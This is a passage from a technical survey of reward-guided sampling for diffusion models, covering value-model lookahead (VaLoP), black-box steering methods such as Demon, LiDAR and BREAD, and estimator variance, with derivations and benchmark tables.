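Kim traces part of the problem to the training images. StitchVM learns from existing image collections with an empty prompt, but during steering the generator is following a specific prompt. Write $q$ for the distribution of training images and $p$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. Even a perfectly trained value model then learns the value under $q$, and its gradient differs from the correct one by

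$$\nabla V_\psi - \nabla V_t^{\text{hard}} = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\,\Big(\mathrm{Cov}_q\big[x_0, r(x_0) \mid x_t\big] - \mathrm{Cov}_p\big[x_0, r(x_0) \mid x_t\big]\Big)$$

The model was trained on the wrong distribution of images. This hardly matters at low noise, where $x_t$ nearly determines the clean image, but at high noise the model's predictions depend on what it learned about images in general from that distribution.

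The size of the mismatch has a simple form. Let $\Delta_t$ be the average KL divergence between the two posteriors at time $t$. Then

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

Adding noise makes the two distributions of noisy states more alike, which reduces the last term and increases the mismatch between the posteriors, $\Delta_t$, from 0 for clean data to the full $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ for pure noise. If the reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the average error of the predicted value is at most $B\sqrt{2\Delta_t}$.

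In the two-point example, suppose only 20% of the training samples were +1, although the generator produces +1 half the time. At $t = 0.5$ and $x_t = 0$, a perfectly trained value model would predict a reward of −0.6 instead of 0, and its gradient would be 1.28 instead of 2. At $t = 0.2$, the error would be negligible for a typical state, which is already very close to one outcome.

Training on the generator's own samples removes the mismatch, but the training targets are still noisy because each noisy state is paired with the reward of only one of the images it could become. At high noise levels, the rewards of these possible images vary widely, so the network needs more data to learn their average.

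### How VaLoP combines the two approaches

The value model is more accurate at lower noise, so it helps to evaluate it slightly ahead of the current state. VaLoP, which Kim published in October 2026, does this in four steps:

1. Compute the velocity $v$ at $x_t$, and take one deterministic step to a less noisy time $s$, usually $0.6t$. The lookahead state is $x_s = x_t - (t-s)\,v$.
2. Compute the gradient of the value model there, $g_s = \nabla V_\psi(x_s, s)$.
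3. Pull the gradient back to $x_t$ with one backward pass through the generator.
4. Return to $x_t$, and take the normal sampling step with the pulled-back gradient added.

The pullback is necessary because the gradient at $x_s$ shows how to change $x_s$, while the sampler can only change $x_t$. By the chain rule,

$$g_t^{\text{VaLoP}} = g_s - (t-s)\, J_v^\top g_s = \frac{s}{t}\, g_s + \Big(1 - \frac{s}{t}\Big) A^\top g_s$$

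where $J_v$ is the Jacobian of the velocity at $x_t$ and $A$ is again the Jacobian of the denoised estimate.

The lookahead state lies on the line between $x_t$ and the denoised estimate, and the ratio $s/t$ sets its position. At $s = t$ there is no lookahead, and VaLoP reduces to StitchVM. At $s = 0$ the lookahead state is the denoised estimate, and VaLoP reduces to DPS if the value model agrees with the reward on clean samples.

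Kim splits the error in the same way. With $P = I - (t-s)J_v$ for the Jacobian of the lookahead step,

$$g_t^{\text{VaLoP}} - \nabla V_t^{\text{hard}}(x_t) = \underbrace{P^\top\big[\nabla V_\psi(x_s, s) - \nabla V_s^{\text{hard}}(x_s)\big]}_{\text{value-model error}} + \underbrace{P^\top \nabla V_s^{\text{hard}}(x_s) - \nabla V_t^{\text{hard}}(x_t)}_{\text{bias of the step}}$$

A longer lookahead reduces the mismatch that causes the value-model error. The step's bias is zero without a lookahead and equals the DPS error when the lookahead reaches the denoised estimate. The best depth should therefore lie between these extremes, unless the value model is perfect or the reward is linear. This argument does not prove that any particular depth is good. The bound applies to the predicted value, not its gradient, and the bias need not grow steadily with depth.

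The two-point example shows how large the step's bias can be. With a perfect value model, $t = 0.5$ and $s = 0.3$, VaLoP's gradient at $x_t = 0$ is 10.9, while the true gradient is 2. At $x_t = 0.5$, VaLoP's gradient is 0.002 and the true one is 0.84. These errors arise because the deterministic step lands at a less noisy state where the outcome looks almost settled, even though it is still uncertain at $x_t$. Two isolated points are an extreme case. For images, VaLoP also rescales its gradient to the length of the StitchVM gradient, which prevents errors of this size in guidance strength but does not correct the direction.

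### Results on images

Kim compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 as the reward, using 200 prompts and three random seeds. VaLoP and StitchVM shared the same value model, and each method had its own tuned guidance strength:

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.286 | 0.987 | 0.694 |
| DPS | 0.361 | 1.130 | 0.711 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 1.302 | 0.647 |
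| VaLoP | 0.382 | 1.332 | 0.726 |

HPSv2 varied by about 0.001 between seeds, so the improvement over StitchVM is not due to chance. VaLoP also recovered the GenEval accuracy that StitchVM had lost. We would expect this if StitchVM's errors were concentrated at high noise, where the generator determines which objects go where.

Kim tested three generators with three rewards each, and in all nine combinations VaLoP achieved a higher target reward and GenEval score than both DPS and StitchVM. VaLoP still had some side effects. When the reward was an aesthetic score, for example, VaLoP raised it from 5.35 to 6.17 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the CLIP score, a standard measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 28.8 to 27.2.

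Varying the depth of the lookahead with everything else fixed gave a clear peak:

| Lookahead ratio s/t | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current state) | 0.358 | 23.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 23.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.382 | 23.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.369 | 23.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.359 | 23.41 |
| 0 (denoised estimate) | 0.352 | 23.30 |

These runs used one seed and a fixed guidance strength, so the score at the current state is lower than StitchVM's tuned result. A short lookahead did best on both measures, and going all the way to the denoised estimate was no better than not looking ahead.

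On the Stable Diffusion models, the pullback mattered more than the lookahead itself. Without the pullback, the HPSv2 score was closer to the score with no lookahead than to the full method's score. On FLUX.1-dev, the lookahead alone raised HPSv2 from 0.314 to 0.327, while the pullback added only 0.002 and lowered the aesthetic score from 5.72 to 5.58. The Stable Diffusion models use classifier-free guidance during sampling and FLUX.1-dev does not, and Kim found that this guidance roughly doubles the asymmetry of the velocity's Jacobian. That may explain why the pullback matters much more on Stable Diffusion, but two model families are too few to be sure.

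Classifier-free guidance also complicates the pullback. Kim sampled at a guidance scale of 4.5, but using the Jacobian at that scale lowered HPSv2 to 0.368, nearly as low as with no pullback. VaLoP therefore computes the Jacobian at a scale of 2 at high noise and 1 afterwards. The formula requires the Jacobian of the velocity that the sampler follows, so the lower scales are justified by experiment rather than by the theory.

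A variant called VaLoP-Fast trains an additional network to predict the pullback correction, so it needs no backward pass through the generator. For a given state, the correction depends on the reward only through $g_s$, so Kim could train the network once with HPSv2 and reuse it for other rewards. VaLoP-Fast reached 0.387 on HPSv2 in the main comparison and outperformed the full method in three of the nine combinations. Its GenEval score in the main comparison was lower, at 0.702.

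### Results on robot policies

For robot policies, Kim replaced the value model with a critic that scores finished actions, and applied it to the denoised estimate of the lookahead state. VaLoP succeeded on 66.3% of LIBERO episodes and 47.4% of RoboCasa episodes, about five and three points more than the unguided policies. VaLoP-Fast reached 67.0% and 47.4%.

VaLoP's advantage over other gradient methods is small. It scored less than one point above QGF on both benchmarks, and AGF scored 65.7% and 45.9%. Kim chose each method's guidance strength by its success rate on the benchmark itself, which tends to inflate every method's score. The improvement over the unguided policy on LIBERO is statistically solid, but differences of about one point between guided methods are not good evidence that one is better.

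As with Stable Diffusion, the lookahead needed the pullback. Without it, the lookahead lowered success rates on all three groups of LIBERO tasks. On the Goal group, success was 79.0% with no lookahead, 76.6% with the lookahead alone, and 80.6% with the lookahead and the pullback.

Kim also trained three value models for the Goal tasks, where the unguided policy succeeded 76.4% of the time, and used each with and without the lookahead:

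| Value model | At the current state | With VaLoP |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on noised actions | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Network stitched to the policy | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Small network trained on the policy's own sampling states | 80.2% | 80.4% |

With 500 episodes per entry, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. But the pattern is what one would expect from the mismatch argument, since the lookahead made almost no difference for the value model trained on the states that occur during sampling. If the same is true for images, better training data for the value model could replace much of what VaLoP adds, without the extra backward pass through the generator.

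## Steering with a black-box reward

Many useful rewards provide no gradient. The size of a JPEG file is a whole number of bytes that depends on rounding during compression. A vision-language model behind a commercial API returns only text, and a person gives only a rating. A docking program estimates how tightly a molecule binds, but not how that estimate would change if an atom moved. A rule about a DNA sequence can't have a gradient because the letters are discrete.

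Without the reward's gradient, a sampler can still generate candidates and score them. It can then combine the noise that produced the high-scoring candidates, weight a fixed set of finished samples, keep only one candidate, or fit a differentiable model to the scores. Most published tests use a neural reward such as ImageReward and ignore its gradient. This allows a comparison with gradient methods, but neural rewards change smoothly and can rank almost any two images, so these tests are probably easier than tests with a pass/fail reward.

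### Combining the noises behind good candidates

Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, replace the random noise in each sampling step with a better one. A step of their method, Demon, goes as follows:

1. Draw $K$ random noises, usually 16, and take a trial step from $x_t$ with each.
2. Run a deterministic sampler from each trial state to a finished image, and score that image.
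3. Give each noise $\varepsilon_k$ a weight $b_k$ that depends on its score $R_k$.
4. Add up the weighted noises, rescale the sum, and take the real step with the result.

In $d$ dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, and the network has learned to expect this. The combined noise is therefore

$$\varepsilon^\star = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{\sum_k b_k\, \varepsilon_k}{\big\|\sum_k b_k\, \varepsilon_k\big\|}$$

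Yeh and colleagues propose two rules for the weights:

$$b_k^{\text{tanh}} = \tanh\Big(\frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\tau}\Big), \qquad b_k^{\text{Boltzmann}} = \frac{e^{R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average score of the $K$ candidates. The tanh rule is close to the zeroth-order estimator with $\bar{R}$ as its baseline. A noise that scores below average gets a negative weight, so the sampler moves in the opposite direction, and the tanh limits the influence of extreme scores. By default, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores, so multiplying the reward by ten changes nothing. The Boltzmann weights are always positive, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the sampler takes the highest-scoring noise.

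The rescaling makes the tanh rule steer strongly. If the score is a linear function of the noise and $d$ is much larger than $K$, the best of 16 noises has an average component of about 1.8 standard deviations along the value gradient, while the tanh combination has about 3.9. The tanh component grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so using more candidates also strengthens the guidance. The tanh rule has no temperature $\alpha$, and it pushes samples toward high rewards but is not designed to sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

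The experiments are consistent with this. On SDXL, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, the tanh rule averaged 7.45 with 8 candidates per step, 7.84 with 16 and 8.18 with 32. Taking the best of 16 noises at each step gave 7.50.

### Predicting the outcome with a deterministic sampler

Yeh and colleagues score each trial state by one deterministic continuation rather than by an average over many random ones. They prove that the resulting error vanishes as the sampler's own noise goes to zero, and argue that it should be small when the reward has little average curvature. But if the deterministic continuation lands on a sharp peak of the reward, the state's score will be too high, because most random continuations would miss the peak.

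In the two-point example, the deterministic sampler sends every state above 0 to +1 and every state below 0 to −1. For a step from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.45$ at $x_t = 0$, the zeroth-order estimate from these predictions averages 2.5, while the correct next-state gradient is about 1.8. Differentiating the same predictions would give 0, so their scores are much more useful here than their gradients. But the estimate grows without limit as the steps shrink, because the noise that smooths the jump between −1 and +1 shrinks too.

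Yeh and colleagues compared the aesthetic score of the deterministic prediction with the average score over random continuations on images of animals. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.08 points at a noise level of about 0.33 and 0.40 at 0.93. A consistency model, a network that jumps to the finished image in one step, was about ten times faster but raised these errors to 0.17 and 0.49. With five minutes per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, its speed allowed four times as many sampling steps, and the aesthetic score reached 7.27, against 6.72 with the more accurate predictions.

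The main comparison gave Demon and best-of-N, which generates many images and keeps the best, the same time per image:

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5 seconds |
| Best-of-N, chosen separately for each column | 6.32 | 1.69 | 18 minutes |
| DOODL, using aesthetic gradients | 5.59 | −0.68 | 18 minutes |
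| Demon, aesthetic reward | 7.35 | −0.03 | 18 minutes |
| Demon, sum of four rewards | 6.53 | 1.81 | 18 minutes |

Demon raised the aesthetic score far more than best-of-N did, but images guided by that score alone matched their prompts no better than before, because the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input. When guided by the sum of four rewards, Demon beat best-of-N on all four, even though best-of-N could use a different image for each. Yeh and colleagues also report a score of 8.57 on animal prompts, which took 64 candidates per step and 79 minutes per image.

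Two further tests used rewards that really have no gradient. In the first, the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were told to play a role, such as a journalist looking for an eye-catching illustration, and judge the candidates. The models were more accurate at choosing between two images than at picking the best 8 of 16, so about 32 pairwise comparisons per step were used to split the candidates into a better half, which scored +1, and a worse half, which scored −1. PickScore rated the guided image higher than the unguided one for all four roles. The margin was large for the researcher role with GPT-4o, at 69% against 9%, and negligible for the journalist. Each role was tested with only one prompt, and PickScore did not take the roles into account.

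In the second test, one author picked favourites from 16 previews at each step, trying to match a picture of a cat. The similarity between the generated image and the target, measured with a separate vision network, was 0.71 with guidance and 0.62 without. Since the test produced a single image and was run by one of the method's inventors, it shows little more than that the interface works. The method is also demanding, since a full run with 16 candidates at each of 64 steps needs 1,024 scores.

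### Scoring the noisy state itself

The smoothed-reward estimator in *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, described earlier, scores perturbed copies of the noisy state itself, so it has no lookahead. In the image experiments, it uses 32 copies per step, with perturbations as large as the noise the sampler adds at that step. It also subtracts the mean of the copies' rewards from each reward and divides by their standard deviation.

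The reward of a noisy state can be very different from its value, so this guidance may be badly wrong early on. The method compensates by moving through the noise levels more slowly. The extra steps give the samples time to settle into each intermediate distribution, and an early mistake matters less if the last distributions are correct. The convergence proof shows that, under suitable conditions, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to the slowdown. The proof assumes exact gradients of a smooth reward, so it does not cover errors from estimating the gradient with 32 scores.

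The experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used four prompts. For one of them, a festival poster with a brass fox, guidance by PickScore reached 24.2, against 23.1 for the same estimator in an ordinary flow sampler with the same number of steps. For the aesthetic score, the results were 6.06 and 5.98, a difference well within the spread of the ten runs. Each image took 160 steps, which required 5,120 scores.

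In two-dimensional tests, slow annealing also came much closer to its target than DOIT, a method that adds a Boltzmann-weighted average of random noises to each step. On one task, the KL divergence from the target was about 0.5 for slow annealing and 1.3 for DOIT. But slow annealing had exact gradients in these tests, while DOIT had only four scored noises per step, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods compare on black-box rewards.

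### Searching over the starting noise

A deterministic sampler adds no noise along the way, so the starting noise is the only thing left to adjust. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*, search this noise in alternating rounds. The first round creates three neighbours of a base noise $z$, each rotated about 26 degrees away in a random direction $\hat{w}_i$, and generates and scores an image from each. The differences in score give a surrogate gradient:

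$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{R(m_i) - R(z)}{\sum_j R(m_j) + R(z)}\; \hat{w}_i$$

where $m_i$ is the $i$-th neighbour. The second round tilts the three directions toward $g$ and tries again. If the best neighbour beats the base noise, it becomes the new base, and otherwise the search restarts from fresh noise. When the sampler is stochastic, the method also refines the noise at six later steps.

The denominator preserves the sign of $g$ only if the rewards have a positive sum. ImageReward can be negative, and a negative sum would make $g$ point away from the better images. Even with the right sign, $g$ combines only three random directions in a space with many thousands of dimensions, so it can capture only a small part of the true gradient.

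The results suggest that the rounds that use $g$ still help a little. On FLUX.1-dev, with ImageReward as the reward and a budget of 1,000 network evaluations, the complete method reached a GenEval score of 0.754, compared with 0.710 for best-of-N and 0.652 without any search. Without the rounds that use $g$, the method reached 0.732 with the same budget, so most of the gain over the unguided model comes from trying noises and keeping the best ones.

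Direct noise optimisation, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the whole sampling run as a function $x_0 = M(z)$ of all the noise that goes into it, and changes $z$ to raise the reward. With a differentiable reward, it can backpropagate through the run, as DOODL and D-Flow do. When the reward is not differentiable, the method can still compute the generator $M$'s part of the gradient and needs to estimate only the reward's part.

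To do this, the method perturbs $z$ slightly, generates a second image, and compares the two images and their scores:

$$u = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\big(r(M(z + \mu\xi)) - r(M(z))\big)\,\big(M(z + \mu\xi) - M(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $\mu$ is a small number. Backpropagating $u$ through the generator gives the update $J^\top u$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $M$. If the reward is smooth, $u \approx \mu^2 J J^\top \nabla r$, and the dot product of the update with the true gradient, $J^\top \nabla r$, is $\mu^2 \|J J^\top \nabla r\|^2$. This is never negative, so a small update raises the reward on average.

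A simpler version would add noise directly to the pixels of the finished image, but the reward would then score noisy images unlike its usual inputs. The formula avoids this because both of its images come from the generator. It does require a backward pass through the entire sampling run at every update, so the method suits a user who has the generator's weights but can get only scores from the reward.

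### Weighting a fixed set of finished samples

All these methods need new scores as the search or the sampling proceeds. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, score a set of images once per prompt and reuse them at every step. Their method is called LiDAR. It rests on Bayes' rule, which turns an average over the posterior into an average over ordinary samples from the model:

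$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p}\big[p(x_t \mid x_0)\, e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p}\big[p(x_t \mid x_0)\big]}$$

The samples on the right do not depend on $x_t$, which appears only in the Gaussian density $p(x_t \mid x_0)$. With a set of samples $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the gradient of the logarithm has a simple closed form:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t(x_t) \approx \frac{a_t}{b_t^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w_i^r - w_i\big)\, x^{(i)}$$

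The weights $w_i$ are proportional to $e^{-\|x_t - a_t x^{(i)}\|^2 / 2b_t^2}$, so they favour samples that could have produced the current state. The weights $w_i^r$ include an extra factor of $e^{r(x^{(i)})/\alpha}$, and each set adds up to 1. The sum therefore estimates how far the reward moves the denoised estimate, which is how the covariance identity describes ideal guidance.

LiDAR generates the set with a fast sampler, typically 50 images in five steps each, and scores them. It then generates the final image with the full sampler, adding the guidance at each step, multiplied by a tuned strength. The reward only has to return one score per image, but it must rank rough, few-step images sensibly. The same scores can be reused for every image the user requests for that prompt. Kim and colleagues tested ImageReward and CLIP, both neural networks, so we don't know how well LiDAR works with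 a simulator or a pass/fail rule.

In the two-point example, a set with one sample at +1 and one at −1 gives the exact guidance, 1.52 at $t = 0.5$ and $x_t = 0$, because those are the only possible outcomes, but fifty images cover very few of the possible outcomes for a prompt. For large images, the distance term also overwhelms the reward, as it does in Weighted Diamond Maps, so the guidance would vanish at moderate noise and an ordinary temperature.

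Kim and colleagues use a temperature of 0.0002, at which a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies a weight by $e^{50}$. At high noise, the guidance should then pull the sample toward the highest-reward image in the set, and it should fade once distance dominates the weights. This is a reasonable way to steer, but it is far from sampling a moderately tilted distribution. The low temperature also makes their error bound uninformative. The bound shrinks as the fast sampler takes more steps, but it contains a factor of $e^{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\alpha}$, which is enormous here.

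The results are nevertheless good. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 sampling steps and ImageReward as the reward, Kim and colleagues compared LiDAR with two gradient methods. One was Universal Guidance, and the other was DATE, which uses reward gradients to adjust the numerical representation of the prompt:

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Time for four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.00 | 0.426 | 7 seconds |
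| Universal Guidance | 0.33 | 0.355 | 58 seconds |
| DATE | 0.36 | 0.438 | 33 seconds |
| LiDAR | 0.38 | 0.478 | 13 seconds |

Universal Guidance raised the target reward but made images follow their prompts less accurately, while LiDAR improved both. Kim and colleagues note that images in the set with high ImageReward scores also tend to do well on other measures. LiDAR can only pull samples toward images that the generator produced, which should leave less room for adversarial pixel patterns. On SDXL, LiDAR raised the GenEval score from 0.545 to 0.585, compared with 0.570 for DATE. LiDAR reached 0.598 when a one-step generator supplied 100 images for the set.

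Even three very rough images raised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.11, with less than half a second of extra time. Pulling samples toward the good images seems essential, because two existing methods that only push samples away from unwanted images (here, the low-scoring part of the set) left ImageReward at 0.01 or below.

### Choosing one candidate

The sampler can also pick one of its candidates and continue from there. Soft value-based decoding, which Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this at every step. It draws $K$ possible next states from the pretrained model, estimates the value of each, and chooses one with probability

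$$w_k = \frac{e^{V(x^{(k)})/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{V(x^{(j)})/\alpha}}$$

The simplest way to approximate the value is to evaluate the reward at the denoised estimate. This introduces the Jensen gap but needs no backward pass. Alternatively, a trained network can predict the value.

Choosing one candidate is closely related to averaging the noises. If the next states are $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon_k$, the chosen state is on average $\mu + \sigma\sum_k w_k \varepsilon_k$, where the sum is the Boltzmann-weighted average of the noises before any rescaling. With many candidates and a small step, the average shift $\sigma\sum_k w_k \varepsilon_k$ approaches the ideal shift $\sigma^2 \nabla V/\alpha$. The two-candidate sampler of Zhu and colleagues works on the same principle.

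An average of 16 noises with equal weights is only a quarter as long as a single noise, so an averaging method has to rescale it or add fresh noise. A method that chooses one candidate needs neither correction, because the pretrained model produced that candidate. Choosing among $K$ candidates also can't make any next state more than $K$ times as likely as it was under the pretrained model, however low the temperature, whereas the tanh rule in Demon has no such limit. The limit keeps each step close to what the pretrained model would normally do, but it also restricts how strongly the sampler can steer.

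Sequential Monte Carlo is a particle method, like the one in GLASS Flows. It keeps $N$ partly denoised samples, called particles, and every so often resamples them with replacement, favouring those with high weights. Copies of the same particle then diverge as the sampler adds fresh noise. At the first resampling, a particle's weight is $e^{r(\hat{x}_0)/\alpha}$. Later weights use the change in $r(\hat{x}_0)$ since the previous resampling, because using the full reward again would count it twice.

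In theory, resampling can correct for errors in earlier value estimates with enough particles, because the final weights can use the true reward of the finished samples. Soft value-based decoding chooses separately at each state and has no such correction, so a wrong value estimate biases its output even with unlimited candidates.

With few particles, resampling's advantage over best-of-N is mostly theoretical. Dai and colleagues found that resampling scored 0.721 on GenEval with FLUX.1-dev, only slightly above best-of-N's 0.710. Kim and colleagues found that resampling with four particles produced four nearly identical images. This is a problem for a user who asked for four alternatives, though it may be acceptable when only one good image is needed.

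### Why selection suits discrete data

Text, DNA and protein sequences consist of separate symbols. A common kind of discrete diffusion model replaces symbols with blanks during training and learns to fill in the blanks. At each sampling step, the network outputs a probability for every symbol at every blank position, and the sampler fills in some of the blanks at random.

Most of the constructions so far do not work for discrete sequences such as DNA. There is no Gaussian noise to combine, and a point halfway between the letters A and G is not a DNA letter. The denoised estimate is a table of probabilities, which a reward program that takes only sequences as input cannot score. Gradients with respect to the symbols do not exist, although some methods approximate them by treating the symbols as continuous.

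The value function and the soft Bellman equation remain valid, because they involve only probabilities and rewards. The optimal step still multiplies the pretrained model's probability of each next state by $e^{V/\alpha}$. Computing this for every possible next state usually takes too much computation. A DNA sequence of 200 letters has 600 possible single-letter changes, and a sampling step may fill in many positions at once. Selection avoids this by drawing a few candidate next states from the model and estimating the value of each. To estimate these values, the sampler can fill in the remaining blanks and score the resulting sequences.

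Suppose the first letter of a two-letter sequence is already A, and the model fills in the second with A or G with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the letters match and 0 if they differ, and $\alpha = 1$. Under the exact tilt, the letters match with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. Choosing between two candidates gives 0.62, because half the time both candidates are the same. Four candidates give 0.68. With few candidates, selection steers more weakly than the exact tilt at the same temperature, but every output is a valid sequence.

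Sequential Monte Carlo works the same way on discrete data, because copying and deleting sequences requires no arithmetic on their symbols. Li and colleagues tested soft value-based decoding on DNA and RNA sequences as well as on images and molecules.

### Fitting a differentiable surrogate

A method that needs thousands of scores per image is impractical if each score requires a laboratory experiment or an hour of simulation. *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (Hu, Sonker et al., 2026) presents BREAD, which is designed to work with around 50 scores. BREAD fits a differentiable model, called a surrogate, to all the scores so far and steers with the surrogate's gradient.

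The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of a new sample from its similarity to samples with known scores. A kernel function $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity. After $n$ scores $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - k_x^\top (K + \nu^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

Here $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the scored samples, $K$ contains the similarities among those samples, and $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise in the scores. If the kernel is smooth, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have gradients even if the reward does not. Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging similarity, so a neural network first reduces each sample to a few numbers.

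BREAD starts with scores for 20 unguided samples and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores.
2. Generate a new sample, adding the gradient of the surrogate at the denoised estimate to each sampling step.
3. Obtain the true reward of the finished sample.
4. Add the sample and its score to the data.

One version steers toward samples whose predicted score matches a chosen target. The other follows the gradient of the upper confidence bound, $\mu + \lambda\sigma$. This favours samples with a high predicted score and also samples for which the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, where a new score would be most informative.

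The surrogate uses its data much more efficiently than perturbation does, because it reuses each score at every later step and in every later sample. A zeroth-order estimator uses a batch of scores to estimate one gradient at one state and then discards them. Another batch would give a different estimate, whereas the surrogate's gradient has no random variation for a given set of data. But the surrogate's gradient can be consistently wrong, and repeating the calculation will not reveal the error.

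Suppose the true reward is $r(x) = x$, and a Gaussian process with kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ has seen exact scores at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Its gradient is about right between the two points but soon fails outside them:

| Position | True gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.70 |

Away from the data, the surrogate's prediction returns to its default of 0, so at $x = 2$ it steers in the wrong direction. The upper confidence bound helps because the uncertainty grows in the same region. With $\lambda = 2$, the gradient at $x = 2$ becomes +0.39, so the sampler moves outward and obtains a score there, which corrects the surrogate. BREAD replaces random error, which more scores at the same state would average out, with systematic error, which shrinks only with new scores from the regions the sampler is moving into.

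Hu and colleagues bound the distance between BREAD's output and its target by a sum of five errors. More reward evaluations reduce only the surrogate's error. The other four come from the starting noise, the network's score estimate, the finite number of steps, and the use of the denoised estimate in place of the posterior. The last is the same Jensen gap that DPS has, because BREAD applies its surrogate exactly as DPS applies a differentiable reward. For the same reason, BREAD needs a backward pass through the generator, as DPS does.

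In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, BREAD matched the style of a Picasso painting about as well as guidance with the exact gradient of the style score. In an example with ImageReward as the black box, the unguided image scored 0.31 and guidance with exact gradients reached 1.61. BREAD with the upper confidence bound reached 1.75 in round 11, and BREAD with a target score reached 1.29 in round 21. BREAD can beat exact gradients because it learns from one image to the next, whereas the gradient method starts over for each image.

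Molecule design is a more realistic test because its docking score, Vina, is not differentiable. For two target proteins, BREAD found molecules with better predicted binding than a neural-network surrogate trained on the same number of scores. It also did better than a method that generated ten unguided molecules per round and tested the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Guiding generation with the surrogate's gradient thus worked better than choosing among unguided molecules, at least with ten to choose from.

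Hu and colleagues also searched for control settings that would put a fusion reactor into a stable, high-performance state. BREAD with the upper confidence bound matched guidance by exact gradients within 30 rounds. This result may not carry over to a real reactor, because the reactor was simulated with neural networks and the reward came from a detector that was right only 72% of the time on simulated runs.

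## Variance and the number of samples needed

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off at any one step, because a sampler averages only a few draws. Averaging $K$ independent draws divides the variance by $K$, so the variance of a single draw determines how many draws the sampler needs. For smooth rewards, this variance is usually much lower for first-order estimates, which use the reward's gradient, than for zeroth-order estimates, which use only its value. The difference grows with the number of dimensions.

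### One step in one dimension

In the earlier one-step example, $x = 1 + 0.5\varepsilon$, the reward is $x^2$ and the true gradient is 2. The first-order term is $2 + \varepsilon$, so its variance is 1. The zeroth-order term is $2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2 + 0.5\varepsilon^3$. For Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^4$ and $\varepsilon^6$ average 1, 3 and 15, and odd powers average 0. The mean square is therefore $4 + 6 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 15 = 25.75$. Subtracting the squared mean, 4, leaves a variance of 21.75.

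Much of this variance comes from the average level of the reward, which contains no information about direction. Subtracting the mean reward, 1.25, changes the term to $-0.5\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2 + 0.5\varepsilon^3$, and the variance falls to 10.5. Other baselines give similar results:

| Estimator | Variance of one draw | Draws needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | 1 | 25 |
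| Reward score, no baseline | 21.75 | 544 |
| Score minus the reward at the centre of the step | 11.75 | 294 |
| Score minus the mean reward | 10.5 | 263 |
| Score minus the best constant, 1.75 | 9.5 | 238 |
| Half the difference between two opposite perturbations | 8 | 200 pairs |

Suh and colleagues use the reward at the centre of the step as their baseline because it takes only one extra evaluation. Opposite perturbations give the lowest variance among the score-based estimators in the table, but each pair needs two scores, so the 200 pairs use 400, more than subtracting the mean reward does.

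A baseline matters more when rewards are far from zero. Without one, adding 10 to every reward in the example would raise the variance from 21.75 to 562 but leave the true gradient at 2. Many preference models produce rewards far from zero. PickScore, for example, gives typical images scores above 20, and the scores of better and worse images often differ by about a point.

### The effect of dimension

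Suppose now that $x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ has $d$ dimensions and the reward is linear, $r(x) = g \cdot x$. Every draw of the first-order estimator equals $g$, so it has no variance at all. Once we subtract the mean reward, $g \cdot \mu$, a draw of the zeroth-order estimator is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(\sigma\, g \cdot \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon = (g \cdot \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$$

Its mean is $g$, and its mean squared length is $\mathbb{E}[(g \cdot \varepsilon)^2 \|\varepsilon\|^2] = (d+2)\|g\|^2$. Subtracting $\|g\|^2$ and averaging over $K$ draws gives the total variance, summed over all coordinates:

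$$\frac{(d+1)\,\|g\|^2}{K}$$

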